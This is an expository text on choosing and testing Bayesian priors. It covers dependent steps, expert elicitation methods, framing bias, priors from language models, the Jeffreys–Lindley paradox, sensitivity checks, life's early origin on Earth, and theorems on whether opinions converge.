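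When multiplying the probabilities, each one after the first has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, but people often estimate each step on its own. This matters when the steps share a cause. Suppose the new theory has a two-thirds chance of being right, and each step has a 95% chance of success if it is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. Each step on its own then has an 80% chance. But the probability that all six succeed is about 50%, nearly twice the 26% from multiplying six 80% chances together. Success at the early steps is evidence that the theory is right, so the later steps should get more than 80%.

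Dependence can also lower the chance that all the steps succeed. If money spent on the early steps is no longer available for the late ones, success at an early step makes success at a later one less likely. If we know only that each of six steps has an 80% chance of success on its own, the chance that all six succeed could be anything from 0% to 80%.

The other common mistake is to leave out alternative routes. The six steps lead to a treatment based on this theory, but if the claim is only that some new treatment will exist by 2040, treatments based on other theories count too. With three independent routes, each with a 26% chance, the probability that at least one works is 60%. An author can push the estimate down by describing a single route in great detail, or up by listing many routes and treating them as independent.

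The number of steps is partly a matter of taste as well. Someone who splits an 80% step into two equally likely parts has to give each part about 89% to keep the total the same. If they give each part 80% instead, the longer list produces a lower answer. A simple check is to estimate the probability of the whole claim directly before multiplying the steps. If the two numbers are far apart, at least one of them is wrong, and looking for the reason usually reveals another way the claim could be true or an overlooked dependence between steps.

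This method can be combined with counting failures. Davidson tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. These versions greatly lowered the chance of early success but made little difference to the estimate for 2036, because the model allowed for the possibility that most of the achievements were already in place by 2020.

### Getting a number out of an expert

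Success rates and lists of steps still leave gaps that someone has to fill with judgment. Experts without statistical training often find it hard to answer when asked directly for a probability. Statisticians use more careful methods, which they call elicitation, to obtain these judgments.

In an **equivalent bet test**, the expert compares a bet on the claim with a bet whose odds are known. UC3M describes a doctor judging whether a patient has a tumour. In one lottery, she wins a holiday if there is a tumour and a chocolate if there isn't. In the other, she wins the holiday with a stated probability and the chocolate otherwise.

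1. Set the second lottery's chance of a holiday at 20%. If she prefers the lottery on the tumour, she thinks a tumour is more than 20% likely.
2. Raise the chance to 60%. If she now prefers the second lottery, she thinks a tumour is less than 60% likely.
3. Keep adjusting until she has no preference. The stated chance is then her probability.

Because the prizes are the same in both lotteries, it doesn't matter how much the doctor likes holidays. This is an advantage over de Finetti's method of asking for a price, where someone short of cash might offer too little. Offering a holiday as a prize if a patient has a tumour is in rather poor taste, so some analysts use a wheel with a red sector instead. They ask whether the pointer is more likely to land on red than the patient is to have a tumour, and adjust the size of the sector until the doctor judges the two equally likely.

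A bet on a hard-to-test claim can't be settled. A holiday that depends on life around Sirius is worth less than one that depends on a wheel, because nobody expects to collect it soon. The expert therefore has to imagine that someone already knows the answer and will pay out on both bets at the same time. This makes the test more artificial, but the expert still has to compare the claim with a probability that everyone understands. Some calibration training uses the same test.

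**Quantile questions** are for unknown quantities, such as how far the sea will rise by 2100. The analyst asks an expert for the median, a figure that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The expert then supposes that the truth is above the median and splits the upper half in the same way, then does the same for the lower half. The analyst fits a curve to the three answers and shows the expert what it implies, for example that a rise of more than a metre has a 12% chance. If that looks wrong, the expert revises the answers. It helps to ask about things people could observe. Few experts can describe their prior for a coin's bias, but many can say how many heads they would expect in twenty tosses.

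*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) describes the main protocols for combining answers from several experts. In the Sheffield method, or SHELF, a facilitator leads a group discussion and the experts work towards a shared distribution, sometimes by placing chips in bins to build a histogram. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and whose ranges are informative. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's numbers and reasons, and then revise their answers.

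The Delphi protocol keeps experts anonymous, which makes it harder for a senior person to dominate. Cooke's protocol weights experts by how well they do on questions with known answers, which reduces the influence of people who are confidently wrong. But experts who do well on those questions may not do as well on a hard-to-test claim.

Eliciting expert judgment takes time. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically lasts three to four months, and that a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

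### How the question changes the answer

The wording of a question can change an expert's estimate even when their knowledge stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group whether African countries made up more or less than 10% of the United Nations, and asked another group the same question about 65%. Both groups then estimated the actual percentage. The average estimate was 25% in the first group and 45% in the second, although the figures in the questions were irrelevant.

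The list of options has a similar effect. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities drift towards an equal share for each option listed. They think people start by giving every option the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. People who do this are applying the principle of indifference out of habit.

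*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the drift by treating the probability a person states as a weighted average of their real opinion and an equal share for each listed option. Suppose an expert really thinks an option has a 10% probability, and the equal share gets a weight of 30%. If the question lists two options, the expert will say 22%, because 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. If it lists five, the equal share is 20%, so the expert will say 13%.

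A question's wording can imply a list of possibilities even when none is written down. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* discusses the question "Will Sunday be the hottest day of the week?" Wording that makes people think "hotter or not" suggests a half, while wording that makes them compare Sunday with the other six days suggests a seventh. Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same drift in people's lower and upper probabilities. Analysts can at least ask the question with two different lists and see how far apart the answers are.

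A related problem is that people may say 50% when they mean "I have no idea". This is fine in a true-or-false quiz, because someone who knows nothing about a statement might as well toss a coin. UC3M gives results for three experts who each judged 50 statements on a scale where 50% was labelled "no idea". Of their 60 answers near 50%, 37 were right (62%). They may have known a little more than they realised, though with only 60 answers this could be luck.

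Outside a quiz, 50% is often a poor way to express ignorance. If someone has no idea which of five candidates will win an election and says 50% for each, the probabilities add up to 250% instead of 100%. Using 50% to mean "don't know" can also distort a survey. If six people say 5% and four say 50% because they don't know, the average is 23%, even though nobody thinks the probability is near that. The median is still 5%. Asking people who answered 50% whether they meant "equally likely" or "don't know" would separate the two groups.

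Very small probabilities are also hard to record. On a ten-centimetre line from impossible to certain, 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of a millimetre from the end, so nobody can mark it. Someone with that opinion who has to answer in whole percentages must choose 0%, which makes the claim impossible, or 1%, which is a hundred times higher than they think. If the question is instead "1 in how many?", they can answer accurately, so the recorded prior changes a hundredfold or more even though their opinion hasn't changed. Equivalent bets and wheels don't help much, because a sector of 1 in 10,000 is too thin to see. UC3M recommends a scale of odds or a logarithmic scale, on which 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are far apart. It may also help to ask first for the order of magnitude and then for a more exact figure.

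### Asking a language model

Since experts are scarce and expensive, several teams have tried getting priors from large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. These models can produce a prior in seconds, and their training text includes much of what experts have published.

Lorenz and Fritz made the most direct comparison between models and experts. They ran a Delphi study with five copies of a model, each instructed to play a different specialist, and gave them questions that human panels had already answered. For one set of questions, the panels estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. Two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of these human panels by 5.0 points, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8 points from the same one.

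The models agreed less with experts on questions further from known facts. The models' median estimates of how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 in a high-warming scenario were about 65 mm, while the experts' median was 120 mm. The two models' medians for 2300 differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

Agreement with experts doesn't guarantee accuracy, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models on questions with known answers. The models predicted how often an AI agent would succeed at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, far better than guessing the other agents' average. But when the agents and tests were anonymous, the models' predictions were close to useless. The models had done well by recognising similar cases, which people can't do for a claim without a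 reference class.

Earlier comparisons were less favourable. Selby and colleagues asked older models about typical results in psychology and compared the answers with those of six psychologists. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the experts', and telling a model to answer as a specialist in a particular field made no noticeable difference.

Several teams tested models' priors against data instead of experts:

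| Test | What the models estimated | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate* | 178 statistics on health, jobs and company finance | A model's prior was worth about as much as five data points |
| Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs | Ranges meant to hold the true value 95% of the time held it 9% to 44% of the time |
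| Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* | The effects of different factors in small data sets | The prior clearly helped on 6 of 18 outside problems and hurt on 4 |

The main weakness is overconfidence. Models often give a reasonable central estimate with a range that is much too narrow. Hobor and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer didn't reliably help, but a statistical correction did. They compared the models' ranges with the true answers to some of the questions, worked out how much wider the ranges needed to be, and widened the ranges for the other questions accordingly. This is a good fix for health statistics, but it needs similar questions with known answers.

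Averaging many answers doesn't help much either. Zou and Liu found that 20 answers from the same model were no more accurate on average than one, because they had nearly the same errors. Even models from two different companies made strongly correlated errors. Agreement among 20 answers is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, and so is agreement among the five "specialists" in a model's Delphi panel. In one of the studies that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, changing the specialist shifted the first-round answers by 2.4 percentage points, while changing the underlying model shifted them by 4.8.

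Language models can still be useful where there is a lot of published evidence. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) found that a model's priors for side effects in clinical trials worked better than priors pooled from earlier trials, and gave results at least as good with 80% of the data. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the size of the errors may have changed.

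A model's probability for a claim is much harder to evaluate when nobody can check the claim. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, found that GPT-4's priors for everyday quantities broadly resembled people's, then used the same method to elicit its priors for speculative events such as the arrival of superhuman AI. If a model's prior for such an event matches the experts', this may be only because its training text included their opinions. Someone who has already taken those opinions into account shouldn't treat the model's answer as independent evidence. The human baseline is uncertain too, because groups of experts disagree so much on these topics, according to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

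A panel of simulated experts is cheap to rerun, so it may be more useful for testing a question than for answering it. In a study of ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their models estimated much lower losses for victims than human experts did. The briefing listed a typical ransom of $550,000 and said that 30% of victims paid. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, but the question was meant to be only about victims who paid. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human experts' median.

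## How much does the conclusion change when the prior changes?

Sensible methods can give priors for the same claim that differ by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. How much this matters depends on the evidence that comes afterwards. These are the posteriors for four priors and three strengths of evidence:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 100 | Likelihood ratio 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
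| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 is strong by most standards. It raises a prior of 10% to about 92% and a prior of 1% to about 50%, but it raises a prior of one in a million only to about one in 10,000, so someone who started there would still think the claim is almost certainly false.

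Measured in percentage points, shared evidence can drive people apart before it brings them together. People who start at 10% and 0.1% are 10 points apart. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 they are 83 points apart, and after 10,000 they are 9 points apart. But their odds keep the same ratio throughout. Odds of 1:9 are 111 times odds of 1:999, and multiplying both by the same number leaves them 111 times apart. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

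log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

If two people start with base-10 log odds of −0.95 and −3.00, a likelihood ratio of 100 adds 2 to each, giving 1.05 and −1.00. The gap stays at 2.05 because both people used the same likelihood ratio. If they use different ones, the gap can grow or shrink.

A given change in the prior odds moves the posterior most when the posterior is near 50%. Doubling the prior odds raises a posterior of 50% to 67%, but it raises a posterior of 1% only to 2%, and one of 99% only to 99.5%.

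### Estimating a quantity and testing a claim

When the aim is to estimate a quantity, the prior usually stops mattering once there are enough data. Suppose two doctors want to know how often a treatment works. One starts with a uniform prior. The other expects a 90% success rate, as firmly as if she had already seen nine successes and one failure. If 3 of the first 10 patients recover, their estimates are 33% and 60%. If 300 of 1,000 recover, the estimates are 30.0% and 30.6%.

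A test of whether an effect exists needs two priors, one for whether there is an effect and one for its size if there is. Unlike "the drug has no effect," the hypothesis "the drug has some effect" makes no definite prediction until someone specifies how large the effect might be. The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio averaged over the prior for the size, so it depends on how wide that prior is.

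For example, suppose 10,000 patients take a drug for blood pressure. Individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 10 units, so the standard error of the average, which is its typical error, is 0.1. The average fall turns out to be 0.196 units. Three analysts all give "no effect" a prior of 50%. For the size of an effect, each uses a bell curve centred on zero, but they choose different widths:

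| Standard deviation of the prior for the effect | Estimated fall, if there is an effect | Bayes factor in favour of no effect | Posterior for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.194 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 units | 0.196 | 15 | 94% |
| 100 units | 0.196 | 146 | 99.3% |

The three analysts agree almost exactly about the size of the effect, but their Bayes factors differ about a hundredfold. The analyst with the widest prior expected effects of dozens of units and gave very little probability to one near 0.2, so under that prior the result counts against the drug. Even with a million patients, the second and third analysts' Bayes factors would still differ tenfold.

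An analyst who tries to be neutral about the size of an effect by choosing a very wide prior can end up nearly certain that there is no effect. Villa and Walker (2015) note in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that the posterior probability of no effect tends to 100% as the prior for the effect gets wider. Nobody who knows about blood pressure would expect a drug to change it by 100 units, but when the quantity is unfamiliar, a very wide prior can look like the modest choice.

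### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Most scientists test for an effect with a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. By convention, a p-value below 5% is "significant". The 5% threshold corresponds to a result about 1.96 standard errors from zero, as in the drug trial. A scientist using this test would therefore report evidence that the drug works, while the second analyst above is 94% sure that it doesn't.

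Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives a formula that shows where the conflict comes from. When the prior for the effect is much wider than the standard error,

Bayes factor for no effect ≈ (τ / s) × e^(−z²/2)

Here τ is the width of the prior for the effect, s is the standard error, and z is how many standard errors the result is from zero. The p-value depends only on z. But s shrinks as the sample grows, so the same p-value goes with a larger and larger Bayes factor in favour of no effect. If the second analyst sees a p-value of 5% every time, with τ at 10 units, the results are:

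| Patients | Average fall | Bayes factor for no effect | Posterior for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.196 | 15 | 94% |
| 16,800 | 0.151 | 19 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0196 | 146 | 99.3% |

The third row matches the conflict Dennis Lindley described in 1957, in which a result is significant at the 5% level but the hypothesis it is supposed to reject has a 95% posterior probability. M. S. Bartlett noticed the same year that the posterior also depends on the width of the prior, which Lindley had left out, and that this makes the posterior much more arbitrary.

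Harold Jeffreys had found the conflict in the 1930s and didn't think it was a problem. According to *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021), he thought that no sensible measure of evidence could use the same number of standard errors for every sample size. This seems right for the last row of the table. If drugs that work usually change blood pressure by several units, an average fall of 0.02 is more likely to be due to chance than to an extraordinarily weak drug.

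A common objection is that no drug has an effect of exactly zero, so the test gives a substantial probability to something that can't be true. Wagenmakers and Ly reply that the paradox doesn't need an exact zero, because it arises whenever the sceptic's prior is more concentrated near zero than the believer's. Cousins adds that physicists often believe their standard theory is correct to far more decimal places than they can measure. He also says statisticians still haven't agreed on how to resolve the paradox.

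The width of the prior is much less likely to change the conclusion when the result is very strong. In 2012, two teams at the CERN laboratory announced a new particle, the Higgs boson, based on results about five standard errors from what they would expect without it. For the Bayes factor to favour "no particle" at five standard errors, the prior for the effect would have to be about 270,000 times as wide as the measurement error, compared with 90 times at three standard errors.

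### Ways to measure sensitivity

The simplest check is to repeat the calculation with other priors that someone could reasonably hold, as Davidson did when he gave low and high estimates beside his central one. The difficulty is deciding which priors to include. One answer, which James Berger helped develop, is a contamination class. The analyst keeps the original prior but admits some chance, ε, that it is badly wrong:

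new prior = (1 − ε) × original prior + ε × any other prior

The analyst then finds the lowest and highest posteriors that any choice of "other prior" could produce. Suppose the original prior is 1%, ε is 10% and the likelihood ratio is 100. The other prior can be anything from 0% to 100%, so the new prior is between 0.9% and 10.9%, and the posterior is between 48% and 92%.

Very small priors are fragile under this test. Someone who gives a claim one chance in a million has a posterior of 0.01% after the same evidence. If they allow a 1% chance that their reasoning was worthless, and that the right prior in that case could be anything, their posterior could be as high as 50%. This is the worst case, in which the other prior is certainty, but it shows that people have to be very confident in their reasoning before they can rely on a prior of one in a million.

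Another approach is to start from the conclusion and work back to the prior. The statistician I. J. Good suggested this in 1950, and Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, have developed it further:

required prior odds = desired posterior odds / likelihood ratio

Good's example was extrasensory perception (ESP). Suppose someone guesses random digits from 0 to 9. Each guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being correct without ESP, and Good assumed that it was certain to be correct with ESP. Three correct guesses in a row have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so anyone who still thinks ESP is less likely than not must have started with odds below 1 to 1,000. Anyone who still thinks so after 20 correct guesses must have started with odds below 1 to 10^20. Most people would suspect cheating long before that, but the calculation leaves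 out this third hypothesis.

The same method works for the size of an effect. Held and colleagues discuss seven trials of steroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The combined estimate was that steroids cut the odds of death by 34%, with a 95% range of 18% to 47%. To find how sceptical a doctor would have to be to remain unconvinced, we can take a bell-curve prior centred on no effect and narrow it until the 95% range of the posterior just reaches no effect. The doctor would have to be 95% sure, before seeing the trials, that steroids wouldn't lower the odds of death by more than about 12% or raise them by more than about 14%. Other doctors can then discuss whether anyone had good reason to be so sure.

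Working backwards to find the prior a conclusion requires isn't cheating if a critic publishes that prior and asks whether anyone could defend it. Some statisticians object that the method lets people pick whichever prior gives the answer they want, and that is a risk if they present the result as their own prior.

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) proposes an automatic check for models with many unknown quantities. The check raises the prior to a power α, which weakens the prior if α is below 1 and strengthens it if α is above 1, and measures how far the posterior moves. In one of the paper's examples, the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the data alone would give an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 1. The posterior average is 4.3, but it rises to 4.6 if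 α is 0.5 and falls to 3.8 if α is 2.

They do the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like having more or fewer observations, and compare the two effects. If the posterior is sensitive only to the likelihood, the data dominate. If it is sensitive to both, the prior and the data may be in conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data contain little information. Their software flags a quantity when doubling α would move its posterior by more than a set distance, equivalent to shifting the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations.

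In a model that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, the check flagged only the wrist measurement. The modellers had used the same prior for every measurement, but wrists vary much less than abdomens, so they had accidentally made the prior far too restrictive for wrists. Correcting it changed the wrist's estimated effect from −1.45 to −1.86.

Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior until their sensitivity check stops flagging it. Someone who chose a prior for good reasons may be right to keep it even when it is flagged. The check can also miss problems because it varies the prior by raising it to a power, which can't shift the prior's centre without changing anything else.

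Another of their examples is closer to situations where people lack a reference class. A researcher believes that an event happens about once in 1,000 cases, then observes 100 cases in a new population and doesn't see it. If the prior carries as much weight as 1,000 earlier cases, the estimate falls only from 0.10% to 0.09%. With a uniform prior, it would be 0.98%, more than ten times as high. A hundred cases are too few to show which estimate is better.

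### Life's early start on Earth

Life appeared fairly soon after Earth became habitable, and many people take this as evidence that life starts easily. A commentary on one fossil discovery said that life is "not a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing". This inference is a good test of how much the prior matters because the evidence is simple, everyone has the same single example, and nobody knows how often life starts on planets like Earth.

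Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, asked how much evidence life's early start provides about how readily life arises. They assumed that life arises at random at a constant rate, λ, on a planet with suitable conditions. The probability that it arises within a time t is then 1 − e^(−λt).

We couldn't have found ourselves on a planet where life started too late for intelligent beings to evolve by now. In the case that Spiegel and Turner call optimistic, life started within 0.2 billion years of Earth becoming suitable, and it had to start within 3 billion years for us to be here. If the rate at which life starts is very high, an early start was practically certain. If the rate is very low, life started only once and was equally likely to start at any point in those 3 billion years, so the chance that it started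 in the first 0.2 billion is 1 in 15. The early start therefore favours a very high rate over a very low one by a likelihood ratio of about 15.

With less favourable dates, where life may have taken 0.8 billion years to start and had to start within 0.9 billion, the ratio is only 1.1.

Spiegel and Turner then applied three priors to the optimistic case, all allowing average waiting times for life of up to at least a trillion years. These are the probabilities they imply that the rate is above one origin per billion years:

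| Prior | Before counting the early start | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the rate | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Uniform in the logarithm of the rate | 50% | 88% |
| Uniform in the average waiting time | 0.1% | under 1% |

As with the cube factory, a rate and an average waiting time describe the same thing, but a uniform prior on the rate makes it almost certain that life arises easily, while a uniform prior on the waiting time makes it almost certain that life arises with difficulty. Life's early start on Earth changes neither conclusion. Lineweaver and Davis had earlier found strong support for life being common, but Spiegel and Turner showed that this support came mostly from an unstated prior close to the one in the first row. Brendon Brewer had reached a similar conclusion in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008).

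Spiegel and Turner preferred the logarithmic prior because it treats every order of magnitude alike. But it needs a lower limit, which nobody knows how to set. The 88% comes from setting the limit at one origin per trillion years. If the limit is so low that life would arise about once in the observable universe, the result is only about 60%. They concluded that the early start should encourage people who hope that life is common, but not make them confident. Finding a second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence, because we would exist whether or not life had started a second time.

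Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to avoid arguing about the prior for the rate. He compared two extreme hypotheses, that life typically starts much faster than it seems to have done here and that it typically starts much more slowly. He also treated the time that intelligence takes to evolve as unknown. The main formula can be derived in a few steps:

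1. Let T be how long Earth stays habitable for beings like us, and L the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. Intelligence then took between T₀ and T₀ + L to evolve, where T₀ is the time from that evidence to now.
2. Suppose life starts fast and intelligence evolves slowly. The time intelligence takes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, so it falls in the right range with probability L/T.
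3. Suppose both are slow. The two times are then equally likely to be any pair that adds up to less than T. Plotted on a graph, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. The pairs that fit the evidence fill a square of area L², so the probability is 2L²/T².
4. Dividing the first probability by the second gives odds of T/(2L) in favour of a fast start.

The formula needs a small correction if L is large. If intelligence evolved faster, the odds would only rise, so Kipping treats them as a minimum. With T at 5.3 billion years, the odds in 2020 were 2.8 to 1 or 8.7 to 1, depending on which evidence of early life one accepted. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) updated the odds after other researchers dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. The new date raised the odds to 13 to 1, above the conventional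 threshold of 10 for strong evidence. They stayed above 10 for every possible lifespan of the biosphere.

The odds are Bayes factors, so they equal the posterior odds only for someone who thought beforehand that a fast start and a slow start were equally likely. Other people get different answers:

| Earliest evidence of life | Minimum odds for a fast start | Posterior from a prior of 50% | From 10% | From 1% |
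|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils, 3.5 billion years old | 2.8 | 74% | 24% | 2.8% |
| Fossils, 3.7 billion years old | 3.8 | 79% | 30% | 3.7% |
| Carbon traces, 4.1 billion years old | 8.7 | 90% | 49% | 8.1% |
| Common ancestor, 4.2 billion years ago | 13 | 93% | 59% | 12% |

With a Bayes factor of 13 to 1 for a fast start, someone needs a prior of at least 7% to conclude that a fast start is more likely than not, and 59% to be 95% sure. A chemist who thinks the first self-copying molecule was an enormous fluke could easily start below 7%. Kipping said in 2020 that the Bayes factor gives the odds only if neither hypothesis is favoured in advance. When he needed a full prior, he required it to give optimists and pessimists equal weight, which is the principle of indifference applied to two camps.

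The odds also depend on the assumption that life could start at any time while Earth is habitable. If only the young Earth had the right chemistry, life had to start early or not at all, and an early start is less informative. If the opportunity lasted a billion years from the first oceans, the same reasoning gives odds of about 4 to 1 instead of 13 to 1. Kipping also cautions that the new date for the common ancestor may not survive further study, and that planets with conditions like Earth's may be very rare, so a fast start here wouldn't mean that life is common.

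Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, explain why researchers with the same evidence had used different likelihoods, and show that the formulas are compatible. One formula counts only the date when life began and leaves everything else in the prior, while another also counts Earth's age. As with Jaynes's widgets, people have to say which evidence their prior already includes. Brewer and colleagues add a term for the fact that anyone exists at all, but it rules out only rates so low that observers would be unlikely to arise anywhere. They conclude that life's early start on Earth doesn't rule out pessimistic views about how common life is.

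Kipping's likelihood ratio of 13 to 1 is still useful, although it can't replace the prior. People with very different opinions about the rate can use it if they accept his model and dates, and it is large enough to change a moderate opinion.

### Six psychologists and 1,710 tests

Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, found that conclusions in ordinary psychology experiments depend much less on who supplies the prior than they do in the early-life case. They asked six researchers at the University of Amsterdam, from three fields of psychology, what small-to-medium effects look like in their field. Each expert answered with a histogram, then adjusted a smooth curve fitted to it.

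The experts' most likely values for the difference between two averages varied widely, from 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. Stefan and colleagues then used each expert's priors, along with standard default priors, to recalculate the Bayes factors for 855 published comparisons of averages and 855 published correlations.

| Question | Result for pairs of priors |
|---|---|
| Do both Bayes factors favour the same hypothesis? | In over 90% of tests for most pairs, and 77.5% for the worst |
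| Do both give the same verdict, with 10 to 1 counting as strong evidence? | In 90% or more for many pairs, 80% or less for several, and 47% for the worst |
| How far apart are the Bayes factors? | Mostly within a factor of 3, rarely more than 50 |

One prior never gave strong evidence for an effect when another gave strong evidence against it. The largest disagreements involved one expert who expected effects so close to zero that "there is an effect" was hard to distinguish from "there is no effect". Large differences between Bayes factors often made little difference to the conclusion. For one correlation, two experts' priors gave Bayes factors of about 110,000 and 60,000, but both raised the probability of an effect from 50% to above 99.99%.

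This is good evidence that ordinary differences between experts needn't ruin an analysis, though six people from one university may differ less than experts in general. But these cases were much easier to analyse than a one-off claim. The interviewers told the experts to assume that the effect existed and went in a particular direction, so the experts disagreed only about its size. They never had to estimate how likely it was to exist, which is usually what people disagree about when a claim has no reference class. The tests also had measured data and a standard statistical model, so everyone could calculate how probable the results were for an effect of any given size.

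A prior for whether a claim is true can vary far more than these priors for the size of an effect. Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction from AI ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 2,000 in the odds. If two people started at opposite ends of that range and agreed on how strong all later evidence was, their odds would still differ by a factor of 2,000. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise the higher prior to 99.5% and the lower one to 9%.

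## Will further evidence bring different priors together?

Enough evidence can bring two people's probabilities together even if their odds always differ by a factor of 2,000. If one person's odds in favor of a claim are a billion to one and the other's are 500,000 to one, both are almost certain of it. Bayesians often say that enough data will "wash out" the priors in this way. Several theorems show that it will under certain conditions, but claims without a reference class often don't meet them.

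### What the convergence theorems prove

In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved the best-known result about a single person. Suppose someone with prior P makes one observation after another without end, and the whole endless series would settle whether a claim A is true. Let Eₙ be everything they have seen after n observations. Then, with probability 1:

P(A given Eₙ) → 1 if A is true

P(A given Eₙ) → 0 if A is false

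For example, A could be the claim that a coin lands heads more than 60% of the time in the long run. No finite number of tosses can prove it, but with enough tosses this person can expect to get as close to certain of the right answer as they like.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people in 1962. It uses a measure of how far apart their opinions are:

d(P, Q) = the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) for any event A

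Let Pₙ and Qₙ be their probabilities after n observations. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state the result like this. Suppose P and Q see the same growing body of evidence, which would eventually settle every question they have opinions about. Suppose also that P gives probability 0 to everything that Q gives probability 0. Then:

d(Pₙ, Qₙ) → 0 with P-probability 1

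So the person with prior P is certain of eventually agreeing with the person with prior Q. If the two priors give probability 0 to exactly the same events, each person is certain of eventually agreeing with the other.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved both kinds of result for a whole formal language, one that can express arithmetic and descriptions of observations. Such a language includes hypotheses that no single observation can confirm, such as "every object in this endless series is red". For every statement S in the language at once,

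|P(S given Eₙ) − Q(S given Eₙ)| → 0 with probability 1

The convergence result requires the two priors to be equally dogmatic, where a dogmatic prior gives probability 0 to something that could be true. It also requires observations that can tell any two possible worlds apart.

### When the conditions fail

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives an example of two people who disagree about what is possible. Dan is sure that a coin's chance of heads is below 50% and thinks all the lower values are equally likely. Eve thinks every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the true chance is 40%, they will come to agree. If it is 60%, Eve's estimate will approach 60%, but Dan's can never go above 50%, and the distance between their opinions about future tosses will approach its maximum of 1.

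Before the first toss, Dan is certain that he and Eve will eventually agree, while Eve thinks there is a 50% chance of this. Nielsen and Stewart proved that if two people share evidence that would eventually settle everything, each is certain that the distance between their probabilities will go either to 0 (full agreement) or to 1 (maximal disagreement). Eve's probability of agreement is the share of her prior on possibilities Dan hasn't ruled out.

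Cromwell's rule would prevent this, but as with the dart, nobody can follow it when there are too many possibilities. Two people may then assign zero probability to different possibilities, and Nielsen and Stewart see no reason why rational people should have to agree in advance on which ones get zero.

Reaching the truth "with probability 1" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the probability comes from the person's own prior. Someone with a very strange prior is just as certain of reaching the truth as anyone else. Gaifman and Snir call their results an "inner justification" for this reason, and say that the results don't justify any particular prior.

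### How long does agreement take?

The theorems don't limit how long convergence can take, and Gaifman and Snir wrote that nobody can estimate how long "the long run" is without further assumptions. If each observation has a likelihood ratio of 2, someone with a prior of one in a thousand needs about 10 observations to reach 50%, and someone with a prior of one in a million needs about 20. For any number of observations, some prior above 0 is small enough that it would still be below 50% after them. A useful estimate therefore has to specify both the priors and the strength of the evidence.

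Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, identified cases in which a computer could calculate how fast someone's opinions approach the truth. They say these are the first results of this kind, although the basic theorem is many decades old.

QuantEcon simulated two people, one who initially expected a coin to land heads 11% of the time and one who expected 89%. The coin's real rate was 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss were only about one percentage point apart, but they still differed by 23 percentage points on some claims about the coin's long-run rate. In examples like this one, halving this larger disagreement takes about four times as many observations.

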